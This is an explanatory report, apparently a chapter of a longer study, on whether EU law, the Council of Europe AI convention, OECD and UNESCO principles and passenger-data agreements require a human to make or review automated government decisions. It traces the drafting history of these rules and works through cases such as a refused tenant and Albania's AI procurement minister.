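Member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. Their first compromise appeared to drop the changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, which welcomed the result. In April a weaker amendment came back. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), attributes it to the demands of several delegations and describes it as keeping "the prohibition with limited exemptions". The three exceptions stayed as they were, and only a recital made the contract exception easier to use.

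The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept a condition that the Commission had put in the same recital, that an organisation should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. Very little would change for public authorities. The authorisation route still requires "suitable measures", and the draft still lists human intervention as a minimum only for contract and consent. Governments could have written the CJEU's more protective reading into the article but did not.

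Another part of the June draft would let an organisation reject a request for personal data, or charge for it, if it could demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. The preamble's examples of such an intention include deliberately trying to burden public authorities. This should not affect an honest tenant who wants to know why she was refused, but an authority that receives hundreds of similar requests after a software failure might treat them as a campaign to burden it.

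The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an attempt two weeks earlier had failed and that the revised text gave more protection to trade secrets, as Germany had demanded. Germany still voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) attributes Germany's dissatisfaction to the rules on cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment. The reported objections do not include Article 22.

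The proposed changes are not yet law. Rudl expects the European Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that, so the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set in March cannot be met. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Their committees' joint draft from June largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Commission denies that it wants weaker rules. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, quotes the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, as saying in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation".

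### Competition or tradition?

Practice may vary because governments loosen their rules for fear of falling behind, or because they interpret the same article according to different administrative traditions. If competition were the main cause, stricter countries should follow their permissive neighbours in loosening their rules. If tradition were the main cause, the differences should be older than the GDPR and should last.

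Many of these national practices are older than the GDPR. Swedish agencies automated decisions long before 2018, and the new Act largely confirmed what they were doing. Germany passed section 35a in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, as part of a law to modernise its tax offices. France's caution dates back to a 1978 law that barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing. Rijo's explainer traces Article 22 to that law. The EU generalised the idea in a 1995 directive and carried it into the GDPR.

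Finland is the best evidence against a race to the bottom. In 2023 it chose a much more demanding law than Sweden's, although Sweden, its neighbour and a close economic rival, had been automating under a one-line permission for almost five years. Finland also fits the tradition theory poorly, because it inherited much of its administrative law from Sweden. Particular institutions seem to explain the difference. Finland's constitution makes officials answerable for their official acts, and a parliamentary committee checks bills against the constitution. That committee and a deputy parliamentary ombudsman both objected that automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis, and the government had to provide one.

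The evidence for competition comes from Britain and the Digital Omnibus, where politicians cited economic growth or competitiveness as a reason. But in the Omnibus, the pressure is mainly about companies. In its spring drafts, the Council agreed to ease Article 22's contract exception, which a benefits office can't use. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the Commission's estimate that the package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 and public administrations €1 billion. The British reform is stronger evidence because it frees public authorities from needing a specific law.

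Wanting to save money and fearing a rival country are separate reasons to automate. A finance ministry with a long queue of claims and a small budget would want to automate even without foreign competition. An international agreement to keep human officials could remove a competitive penalty, but it would not reduce the cost of employing them.

So far, institutions and legal history therefore explain the differences between these administrations better than competition does. But legislatures wrote most of these laws when software could do little more than apply fixed rules. Germany and Finland gave up almost nothing by keeping discretionary decisions for humans when no machine could make them. They will give up more as AI systems become able to weigh evidence and write reasons, and a neighbouring country with rules like Sweden's could start using those systems without passing a new law.

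## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention require of governments?

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires states to protect human rights when public authorities use AI, but it does not require a person to make, approve or review any government decision. Its first draft, in 2022, would have given people a right to human review. Negotiators removed that right, and then every other mention of human involvement, before governments adopted the treaty in May 2024. Each state has a lot of freedom to decide what its human rights duties mean, far more than Article 22 of the GDPR gives an EU member state.

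### Which government activities it covers

Article 3(1)(a) of the convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, requires each party to apply the treaty to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". The Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe's official commentary on the treaty, defines "public authority" broadly to include any public body, from a ministry to a town council, and any private person who exercises official power. If a city hires a company to run the software that assesses housing benefit, the convention applies to the company's work too.

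The convention covers only AI, which Article 2 defines as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. Like the AI Act's, this definition excludes programs that only apply rules people wrote, such as the income check that refused the tenant or the maternity pay form in Brazil.

States have a looser duty regarding companies that act on their own account. Under Article 3(1)(b), a state must "address" the risks these companies create, either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those measures can be voluntary schemes, according to the Explanatory Report. Each state declares its choice and may change it at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway chose to apply the main chapters and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared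 that it would apply the main chapters through the AI Act, but it has since postponed many of the Act's duties to December 2027.

The convention has a wide exemption for national security. Article 3(2) does not require a state to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that the state still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Several options under discussion in December 2023 would have limited the exemption to "essential" security interests, but the final text omits that word. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. The Explanatory Report adds that the convention covers a system with both security and civilian uses when an authority uses it for civilian purposes. An immigration office could therefore have duties under the convention to a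 student whose visa application its software rejects, but not to someone the same software flags as a possible spy.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence unconditionally. Article 3(3) exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A pilot that decided real people's claims would presumably lose that exemption.

Article 33 gives federal states another way to narrow their obligations. They can reserve the right to apply the convention in line with their own division of powers, as long as it covers the central government. The central government must then inform its states or provinces of the provisions and encourage them to act. The United States has signed the convention, and its states run unemployment benefits, so such a reservation could exclude a great deal of everyday administration. No signatory has yet made one, but a government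 can still do so when it ratifies.

### What the main articles oblige a state to do

Article 5 requires parties to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. They must also seek to protect public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. Because parties need only "seek" these results, a state that made a reasonable effort and failed would probably not be in breach. The Explanatory Report suggests that states consider, among other things, the risk to effective oversight of the executive. A parliament could cite this to object if a ministry handed its decisions to a system that nobody could question, but Article 5 would not oblige the ministry to put an official back in charge.

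Under Article 8, states must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", but they decide what is adequate. The Explanatory Report counts even ethical guidelines and awareness programmes as oversight, and it only encourages states to include human oversight. It also accepts that even a system's designers often can't trace how the system reached a particular result, and it calls transparency "a question of degree". The CJEU did not accept complexity as an excuse in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

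Article 14, on remedies, would probably be the most useful article for someone whose claim an authority has refused. States must ensure that authorities document their significant AI systems and, where appropriate, give the people affected enough information to contest a decision. Those people must also have an effective way to complain. Article 14 covers decisions that AI "substantially informed" as well as those it made alone, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. It would still cover the tenant's refusal if an official spent 96 seconds confirming it, whereas Article 22 might not.

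Article 14 limits these requirements. A state must provide remedies only for human rights violations, and only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". The Explanatory Report leaves each state to judge whether a system significantly affects human rights and to define "substantially informed". Article 14 also does not require a person to handle the complaint, although a court would surely doubt that a remedy was effective if the software that refused a claim also rejected the appeal.

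Where AI significantly affects human rights, Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", in accordance with applicable international and domestic law. According to the Explanatory Report, the duty is to keep existing safeguards available and effective. A country whose law already lets claimants ask for a human reviewer would therefore have to make that right effective for AI decisions too, but the wording of Article 15 would not require other countries to provide a reviewer. States must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, such as a chatbot on a government website, but nobody has to offer them a person instead.

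Article 16(4) requires a state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure where it considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that wanted to stop software from refusing benefits could cite this article as a reason. But the duty begins only once the state itself has judged the use incompatible, and even then it may choose something milder than a ban.

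A state could let AI decide every benefit claim and still comply with all these articles, as long as it supervised the system, explained refusals and gave people an effective way to complain. Article 7 requires respect for human dignity and autonomy, and the Explanatory Report warns against reducing people to "mere data points", but neither requires a human decision. Other articles cover reporting and supervision. Article 22 of the convention lets states go further than it requires.

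### How negotiators removed the right to human review

The first plans for the treaty were much more ambitious. According to Amoroso, a preparatory committee recommended in December 2021 that the treaty include, as a minimum for the public sector, "a mandatory right to human review" of decisions that AI made or informed.

The chair of the negotiating committee included that right in the first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). Article 7 gave people a right to human review of decisions that AI made or substantially informed, if those decisions affected their human rights or other "legal rights and interests". A claim to housing benefit would clearly have qualified. States also had to offer the option of dealing with a person where appropriate.

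Even this draft would have left domestic law to govern how people exercised both rights, and it would have let states restrict them where this was necessary and proportionate, for reasons that included "the economic well-being of the country". A finance minister could have tried to argue on that ground that reviewing every refusal cost too much. The draft would also have banned some practices, such as public authorities using biometrics to infer people's emotions. The final text lists no banned practices and only requires states, in Article 16(4), to assess whether a ban is needed.

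The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), which the chair prepared that January, kept both rights but narrowed the right to human review to decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms. The tenant would have had to show that her benefit involved one of these rights or freedoms and was more than an entitlement under national law.

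The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (7 July 2023) no longer included human review. Its Article 14 promised procedural guarantees in words close to those of the final treaty, and it kept the option of dealing with a person. An asterisk marks the article as a proposal from the chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so it was the chair who wrote the version without human review. The change came after a first round of negotiations on the earlier text, and the draft gives no reason for it.

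The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December no longer included the option of dealing with a person; states only had to make sure that people knew they were dealing with a machine. Article 15 began by "recognising the importance of human review", but this gave nobody a right to it. The final reading removed that phrase too, and it does not appear in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024), which governments sent to the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly that March.

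Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the concrete level of protection had also fallen elsewhere in the treaty.

The drafting group met behind closed doors, so it is hard to establish who wanted human review removed. Amoroso relays press reports that non-European states pushed to soften the article and that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics saw the concession as part of a wider bargain to win signatures from countries such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. All four have signed, which fits that account but doesn't prove it. European governments could also have had reasons to want the requirement removed. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, does not guarantee that a person will reconsider an automated decision.

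The deletions met opposition inside the Council of Europe. According to Amoroso, the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights called on 13 March 2024 for an "explicit safeguard" of the right to human review of automated decisions. On 18 April the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, unanimously urged governments to put a reference to human review back into Article 15. The Assembly can advise on a treaty but cannot amend it. A month later the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopted the convention with Article 15 unchanged since March.

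### Does human rights law require human review anyway?

Human oversight remains in paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report. Where AI takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the safeguards under Article 15 "should, for instance, include human oversight". This can be either prior approval or later review. Where appropriate, the people responsible for oversight should have the competence, training and authority to carry it out.

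Amoroso concludes that paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report recommends human oversight without requiring it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how to interpret treaties, a commentary can help determine a treaty's meaning as part of its context if the parties accepted it when they concluded the treaty. Amoroso thinks the Explanatory Report might have qualified, since government experts helped to write it and no government seems to have objected. But the report's opening states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so he treats it as a secondary aid, which lawyers may use when the text is unclear. Article 15 is unclear, but paragraph 103 uses the word "should", which expresses advice.

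Although Article 15 doesn't mention human oversight, Amoroso argues that European human rights law requires states to provide it. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must protect people from foreseeable dangers as well as refrain from violating their rights. These duties to protect, known as positive obligations, have traditionally concerned dangers such as hazardous factories and environmental hazards. Amoroso argues that AI is also a foreseeable danger when it decides matters that affect people's rights, so states must take the most efficient general measures to contain it. In his view, these must include human oversight because it makes violations less likely and no technical safeguard can currently replace it.

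Negotiators considered a right to human review and removed it, which is an obvious objection to reading the same right into the remaining text. Amoroso could reasonably reply that they were deciding only what to put in a new treaty. They could not cancel states' existing obligations, which Article 21 of the convention expressly preserves. This reply works best in Europe, where judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind all 46 members of the Council of Europe. The United States, Canada and Japan are outside the court's jurisdiction, although Amoroso notes that other human rights bodies take a similar view.

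He also cites Article 16(2) in support, quoting it as requiring that harmful effects on human rights "are adequately addressed". The phrase is from paragraph 3, which supports him less than his quotation suggests because it only requires states to take measures that "seek to ensure" this.

A bigger problem is that states can generally choose how to meet their human rights obligations, provided they achieve the result, as the Explanatory Report itself notes. If a government could prevent wrongful refusals just as well with more accurate software, regular audits or a second AI system to check the first, it would not have to employ human reviewers. Amoroso's conclusion therefore depends on his claims that human reviewers reduce violations and that nothing else can replace them.

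### Do human reviewers reduce violations?

Amoroso supports these claims mainly by explaining how AI goes wrong. He cites research on its errors, but no comparison of how often authorities violate people's rights with and without a human reviewer.

The answer probably depends on when the person gets involved. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 20 of them. If officials review only refusals that claimants complain about, they can overturn refusals but not add new ones. The number of wrongful refusals can then only fall, though it won't fall far if few people complain, as in Brazil. Now suppose officials must approve all 1,000 decisions before they take effect. They might correct 15 of the 20 wrongful refusals but wrongly refuse 25 other people whom the software would have accepted, which would raise the total to 30. These numbers are invented, and real officials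 may do much better. Still, they illustrate why Amoroso's premise is fairly safe for later review of refusals but needs evidence for prior approval.

Human review may also have no effect on decisions. The Explanatory Report warns of automation bias, where people trust a machine too much and approve its output without question. Amoroso accepts that time pressure, deference to superiors and punishment for mistakes can turn oversight into rubber-stamping. An official who expects trouble for overruling a correct refusal, but not for confirming a wrong one, will tend to confirm. Amoroso recommends training reviewers in how the system fails, designing screens that give reasons and don't nudge them towards accepting the result, and rewarding staff who question results.

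If states must provide human oversight because it prevents violations, then nominal review can't satisfy the duty he proposes. A city that gave its official 96 seconds for a complicated case would fail in that duty much as if it had employed no reviewer.

The claim that nothing can replace a human reviewer may not last. Amoroso wrote in 2025 that machines were unlikely to replicate human judgement in the foreseeable future, and AI systems have since become much more capable. A government could test the claim by giving the same files, some with known mistakes, to trained officials and to a separate AI system and counting the mistakes each found. If the AI system did better, a duty to use the most efficient safeguard would support using it. Someone could still want a human reviewer for accountability, but Amoroso's legal argument is based on preventing violations.

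### Who has agreed to be bound

For now, the convention binds nobody. No other ratification appears to have followed the EU's by early December 2026.

Fifteen of the 21 signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU. The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. It would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the last ratification needed came on 10 January 2027, for example, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the convention would take effect on 1 May. A party can withdraw on similar notice.

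None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, but under EU law, agreements that the EU concludes bind its members. Article 27 of the convention requires them to keep applying EU rules among themselves, so the tenant would still rely mainly on the GDPR and the AI Act.

The United Kingdom, France and Norway have not ratified the convention, and France has not signed it. Some websites nonetheless report that it is already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) was updated in August 2025 to say that the convention would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by countries including these three.

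### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama said decisions on public tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step, and that this would free them of corruption. It is unclear how far this has gone, and software that helps officials draft tender documents would raise far fewer questions than software that awards contracts. Suppose Diella compares the bids for a new road and picks the winner, and a losing construction firm wants a person to look at the decision.

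Diella would come under Article 3(1)(a) because a public authority uses it, and a company that ran it for the authority would have to meet the same standards. If it only ranked bids by a price formula written by officials, it would probably not count as AI. If the bids were for a contract for an army barracks, the defence exclusion would probably apply.

Under Article 5, the opposition in parliament could object that it can question a minister about a suspicious contract but can't usefully cross-examine Diella. The government could reply that Rama is formally responsible for the system and can answer for it. To satisfy Article 8, Albania might need only to publish how Diella scores bids and have auditors check the results.

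The firm would first have trouble with Articles 14 and 15, because they protect human rights and there is no human right to a road contract. It would have to argue that the award affected something like its right to a fair hearing, and Albania would judge whether the effect was significant. The tenant would have an easier case to make, because the Explanatory Report lists welfare benefits among the areas where harmful effects of AI could become human rights violations.

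If the firm got over this hurdle, Albania would have to give it enough information to contest the award and an effective way to complain. The convention allows states to rely on existing bodies, and Albania already has a Public Procurement Commission that hears bidders' complaints. The firm might well get a human decision there, but because of Albanian law rather than the convention. Article 16(4) would hardly help, because the government that appointed Diella is unlikely to consider Diella's role incompatible with democracy.

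Amoroso's argument could take the firm further, since the European Convention on Human Rights already binds Albania. But Diella is an awkward case for his premise. Rama introduced it because people had corrupted public tenders, and an official with the power to overrule it would be a target for bribes. Giving that power to a panel that had to publish its reasons for changing an award, rather than to a single official working in private, might avoid that danger.

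Albania signed the convention on 15 June 2026 but has not ratified it (Council of Europe, 2026). Until it does, general treaty law requires only that it not defeat the convention's purpose, and using AI in procurement would not normally do that. Even if Albania ratified the convention and it entered into force, Diella could keep choosing winning bidders, as long as the government supervised it and any bidder whose human rights were at stake could find out why it had lost and complain.

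## What do the OECD principles and other international rules add?

The OECD's AI Principles encourage public authorities to make sure people can oversee AI, but they are not legally binding and give nobody a right to a human decision. Two treaties on personal data do include such a right. One is open to countries anywhere but is not yet in force, and the other is limited to Africa. States have made more precise promises to each other about airline passenger records, a much narrower subject.

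### What the OECD principles ask for

The principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which governments revised in 2023 and 2024. They address "AI actors", which include any organisation that deploys or operates an AI system, such as a city that uses AI to assess housing benefit claims. Like the AI Act, the principles probably don't cover a simple income check.

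Under Principle 1.2, AI actors should adopt safeguards, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", that suit the context and the state of the art. The 2019 example was "capacity for human determination", which suggested that a person would make the decision. A manager can exercise oversight by watching monthly error rates, without deciding any cases. The OECD doesn't mention this change in its summary of the 2024 revisions, so governments may not have intended to lower the standard. In both versions the phrase is only an example, and an authority could choose other safeguards.

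Under principle 1.3, people adversely affected by an AI system should get information that lets them challenge its output. The principle doesn't specify who should hear the tenant's challenge, so the city could assign that to a second program. Authorities should also explain in plain language what led to a result, but only "where feasible and useful".

Principle 1.4, as revised in 2024, calls for ways to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. This helps more with stopping a faulty system than with correcting decisions it has already made. If the software had wrongly refused 500 tenants, the city could switch it off and still leave all 500 refusals in place.

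Countries that adhere to the principles make only a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to "do their best" to carry it out. By May 2029, five years after the latest revision, an OECD committee must report on how countries are implementing the principles, and it must report at least every ten years after that.

By 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counts Saudi Arabia among ten non-OECD countries that have joined.

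The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed their own AI principles in June 2019, very soon after the OECD's. The OECD describes the G20 principles as drawn from its text. Through the G20, China and Russia, which are not OECD members, have also accepted the 2019 wording about human determination. The leaders called the principles non-binding. Governments with very different views of individual rights could probably agree on that wording because it didn't oblige them to employ human reviewers.

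### How far governments have acted on them

Governments have adopted AI, and principles about AI, faster than controls on it. OECD (2025) analysed 200 uses of AI in government and found that many were still pilots. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) then surveyed 36 of the organisation's 38 members. Thirty-five used AI somewhere in central government, and 27 used it in public services. Germany and the United States did not take part, and the answers cover 2023 and 2024, before most of the EU's AI Act applied.

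All 36 countries reported at least one safeguard, which could be as little as a set of guidelines. Only 14 required a risk assessment before an authority used an AI system. Twelve had internal review committees, and 11 audited systems already in use. Six kept a public register of the algorithms that government uses. Eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI in government, although people in the other countries may still be able to turn to courts and ombudsmen.

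These figures don't show how many countries have a person decide or review individual cases. Finland reported no audits, no review committees and no required risk assessments, yet Finnish law gives a refused claimant the right to a human review. Sweden gave the same three survey answers, but its Administrative Procedure Act contains no such guarantee.

The OECD's newest tool for tracking progress, the OECD.AI Index, published in February 2026, has a similar gap. OECD (2026) presents it as a way to follow how governments implement the recommendation, but it focuses on the five policy recommendations, which concern matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation. Human oversight belongs to the separate list of principles for AI actors, so a country could score well even if software decided all its benefit claims.

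Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is much firmer. It requires federal departments to assess the impact of an automated decision system, and publish the result, before they use it. The directive sorts these systems into four levels of impact, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. Systems that could do serious or lasting harm to someone's rights or livelihood also need prior approval. The directive took effect in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles, so Canada wasn't carrying out an OECD commitment.

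In the 2026 survey, half of the countries said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings or efficiency, but only ten of the 36 had measured the impact of any of their AI projects. The OECD questions whether governments are responding more to "expectations and pressure" than to demonstrated value. If so, some governments may fear falling behind competitively without ever having tried to measure the disadvantage.

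### From recommendations to rights

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was more specific in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It recommends that people be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. The tenant needs exactly this kind of later review by somebody with real authority. UNESCO also recommends that a human make the final decision where the effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse. But its Recommendation is no more binding than the OECD principles. States report to UNESCO on their progress every four years, and many have gone through its readiness assessment, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a survey by the Center for AI and Digital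 Policy, an American non-profit. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

A treaty can turn this kind of advice into a right. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, dates from 1981 and is open to countries outside Europe. A 2018 protocol rewrote it as *Convention 108 Plus*. Article 9(1)(a) of the new version gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

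The last part of that sentence makes it a right to be heard, which is not quite the same as a right to a human decision. In 2018 the difference hardly mattered, because a program couldn't do much with a letter from a tenant. An AI model can now read her explanation that the city mistook a one-off payment for regular wages, and correct the figure. A government might argue that the model had taken her views into consideration. Under the treaty's official commentary, people should be able to put their arguments "in a meaningful manner". A court could decide that this requires a human reader, but the article doesn't expressly require one.

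Under Article 9(2), the right doesn't apply if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Article 22 of the GDPR has almost the same exception. Article 11 allows further exceptions for purposes that include national security and important economic interests of the state, as long as the exceptions are necessary and proportionate.

Another part of Article 9 may be more useful to the tenant. It entitles people to know the reasoning behind data processing when an authority applies the results to them, even if an official confirmed the decision.

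None of this is in force. The protocol originally needed every party to Convention 108 to ratify it. Since October 2023, it has needed only 38 ratifications to take effect among the states that have ratified it. Moldova brought the total to 34 on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists only two other ratifications after November 2023, by Greece and Monaco, and none since Moldova's. At that pace, the protocol would reach 38 in about 2029.

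Many of the states that have ratified belong to the EU, where Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. Convention 108+ would make more difference in countries such as Argentina, which ratified in April 2023. A committee of the parties would also evaluate how well each state's law implements the treaty, and the Council of Europe requires that committee to report to member governments after each meeting.

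The Council of Europe's AI convention is further from taking effect. On 28 October 2026, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second party to ratify it, after the EU (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states.

The African Union adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. The Malabo Convention needed 15 ratifications to take effect, and Mauritania supplied the last one almost nine years later, in May 2023. The treaty has been in force since 8 June 2023. Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa were not among the first 15 of the African Union's 55 members to ratify it.

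Article 14(5) of the Malabo Convention provides that a person "shall not be subject to" a decision with legal or substantial effects if it is based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of them. Most of this wording comes from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, the GDPR's predecessor. Unlike Convention 108+, Article 14(5) has no exception for decisions authorised by law, so on its face it is stricter.

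A claimant could still have trouble using Article 14(5). A government might argue that simply comparing her income with a limit doesn't evaluate any personal aspect of her, whereas predicting that she is likely to commit fraud clearly would. It might also argue that the protection covers only sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, because the paragraph is in an article about such data. Article 14(5) doesn't mention human review. It forbids the decision but leaves national law to settle what a claimant can demand afterwards. Each party must set up a data protection authority, and how well the right protects claimants will depend mainly on that authority and the local courts.

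### What states promise about airline passengers

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record, which can include the route, seat, phone number and means of payment. Many governments collect these records and run them through software. The software compares passengers with lists of wanted people and looks for patterns that officials associate with crime, such as an expensive ticket bought in cash an hour before departure. A match can lead to questioning, refusal of entry or arrest.

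In 2012 the EU and the United States concluded an agreement on sending passenger name records (PNR) to the US Department of Homeland Security. In Article 7, the United States promises not to take significant adverse action affecting people's legal interests "based solely on automated processing and use of PNR". The EU obtained a similar promise from Australia the same year.

The American promise may not stop officers from letting software select travellers for questioning, because being taken aside for an hour of questions probably does not affect a traveller's legal interests. A traveller also cannot rely on Article 7 in an American court, because the agreement states that it creates no rights under US law. She would have to use whatever remedies American law already gives her. The United States made the promise to the EU, and the EU is the party that can complain if officials break it.

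The EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR) has stricter rules than the GDPR or the directive on police data. Article 7(6) forbids authorities to take a decision that seriously affects a person "only by reason of the automated processing of PNR data". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR and the directive on police data, it has no exception for decisions that national law authorises. Article 6(5) also requires a person to check every match before the authorities act on it. A parliament may therefore let software alone refuse someone housing benefit, but not refuse a traveller entry because of her booking data.

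In Opinion 1/15 (2017), the CJEU explained why it considers the human check necessary. It was examining a draft agreement on sending passenger records to Canada, which contained a promise like the American one. The court said that automated analysis of this kind always has some margin of error, so a person must re-examine every match before anyone acts against a passenger. It blocked the agreement, mainly for other reasons, such as its treatment of sensitive data and how long Canada could keep the records. The EU and Canada signed a new version in 2024.

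Five years later, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court set out what the check should involve. A Belgian human rights group had challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the judges upheld the EU directive, but only on a strict reading. Reviewers must have clear and objective criteria for judging a match and must record how they reached their conclusion. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's result. Article 22 of the GDPR spells out much less for benefit claims.

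The court also ruled out machine learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention. It worried that people might not be able to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would leave her unable to challenge the match in court. France's Constitutional Council had set a similar limit in 2018 for administrative decisions in general.

A version of the promise extends far beyond Europe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets rules for air travel, has 193 member states. Since February 2021, a standard in Annex 9 to its founding treaty has required them not to take significant adverse action against people based solely on automated processing of passenger records. ICAO standards are binding, but a state that can't or won't comply may notify ICAO that its practice differs. The rule is therefore more binding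 than an OECD principle, but states can opt out of it more easily than they can opt out of an EU directive.

### What the human check changes

Passenger records are one of the few areas with published figures on how often reviewers reject the software's results. In 2020 the European Commission reviewed the first two years of the EU directive and reported that in 2019 the software had flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose records national authorities collected. After the human check, officials passed on 0.11% of all those passengers to the police and other bodies that could act.

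Out of 100,000 passengers, the software flagged 590, and the reviewers cleared 480 of them, or about 81%, and passed on the other 110. In *Ligue des droits humains* the CJEU gave a slightly higher proportion for 2018 and 2019, at least five in six. The review was clearly substantive, since without it the police would have received more than five times as many names.

The figures don't show how accurate the reviewers were. Some of the 110 may have been innocent, and the reviewers may have cleared people they should have passed on. Many of the matches were probably easy to dismiss, because booking records often lack a date of birth and the software confuses people who share a name. An official with a second database can sort that out quickly. A benefits officer who must judge whether a waiter's irregular tips count as income has a harder job.

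The arrangement also suits human review unusually well. Officials check only the people whom the software has flagged, so they can't add an innocent passenger to the list. A small unit can manage the workload of 590 files out of 100,000. Having a person check every refused benefit claim would take far more work, because benefits software refuses a much larger share of the people it assesses.

### Why this promise was possible

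After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying there to hand over their passenger records. European law prohibited sending personal data to countries that didn't protect it adequately. An airline that complied with one law risked breaking the other, and if it withheld the records, the American authorities could fine it or refuse to let its planes land. Millions of people fly across the Atlantic every year, so neither side could let the conflict last.

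Each side could therefore put pressure on the other. The EU could credibly threaten to withhold the data, because the CJEU had annulled the EU's approval of an earlier agreement in 2006, and in 2010 the European Parliament had postponed its vote on another and demanded new negotiations. The United States could keep European airlines out, so the EU couldn't simply refuse. Under the 2012 agreement, the United States received the records subject to a set of conditions, including Article 7.

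The EU's leverage explains why the United States accepted conditions at all, but this one was also easy to meet. American border officers already interview travellers in person, so promising that a human would take the serious decisions required few new staff. It is therefore hard to tell how much the EU could have obtained if the promise had been harder to keep.

The ICAO standards also use access to data as an incentive. A state may not stop airlines from sending passenger records to a country whose system complies with the standards, including the one on automated decisions. A government that wants other countries' records therefore has a practical reason to accept that standard. Most governments do want them, because a 2017 UN Security Council resolution against terrorism had already required all states to develop the ability to use such records.

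The EU and the United States later applied the idea more widely in their 2016 "Umbrella Agreement", which covers personal data they exchange for police work and criminal justice. Article 15 prohibits significant adverse decisions based solely on automated processing, unless domestic law authorises them with safeguards that include the possibility of human intervention. That exception makes Article 15 weaker than the passenger data clause, but it covers much more of what governments do.

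This kind of bargain depends on one government needing another's data. It might work for tax offices, which exchange information about foreign bank accounts, or for visa systems that rely on other countries' criminal records. It would be much harder to arrange for housing benefit, because a city decides the tenant's claim with its own records, and no foreign government can withhold them until the city promises her a human decision.

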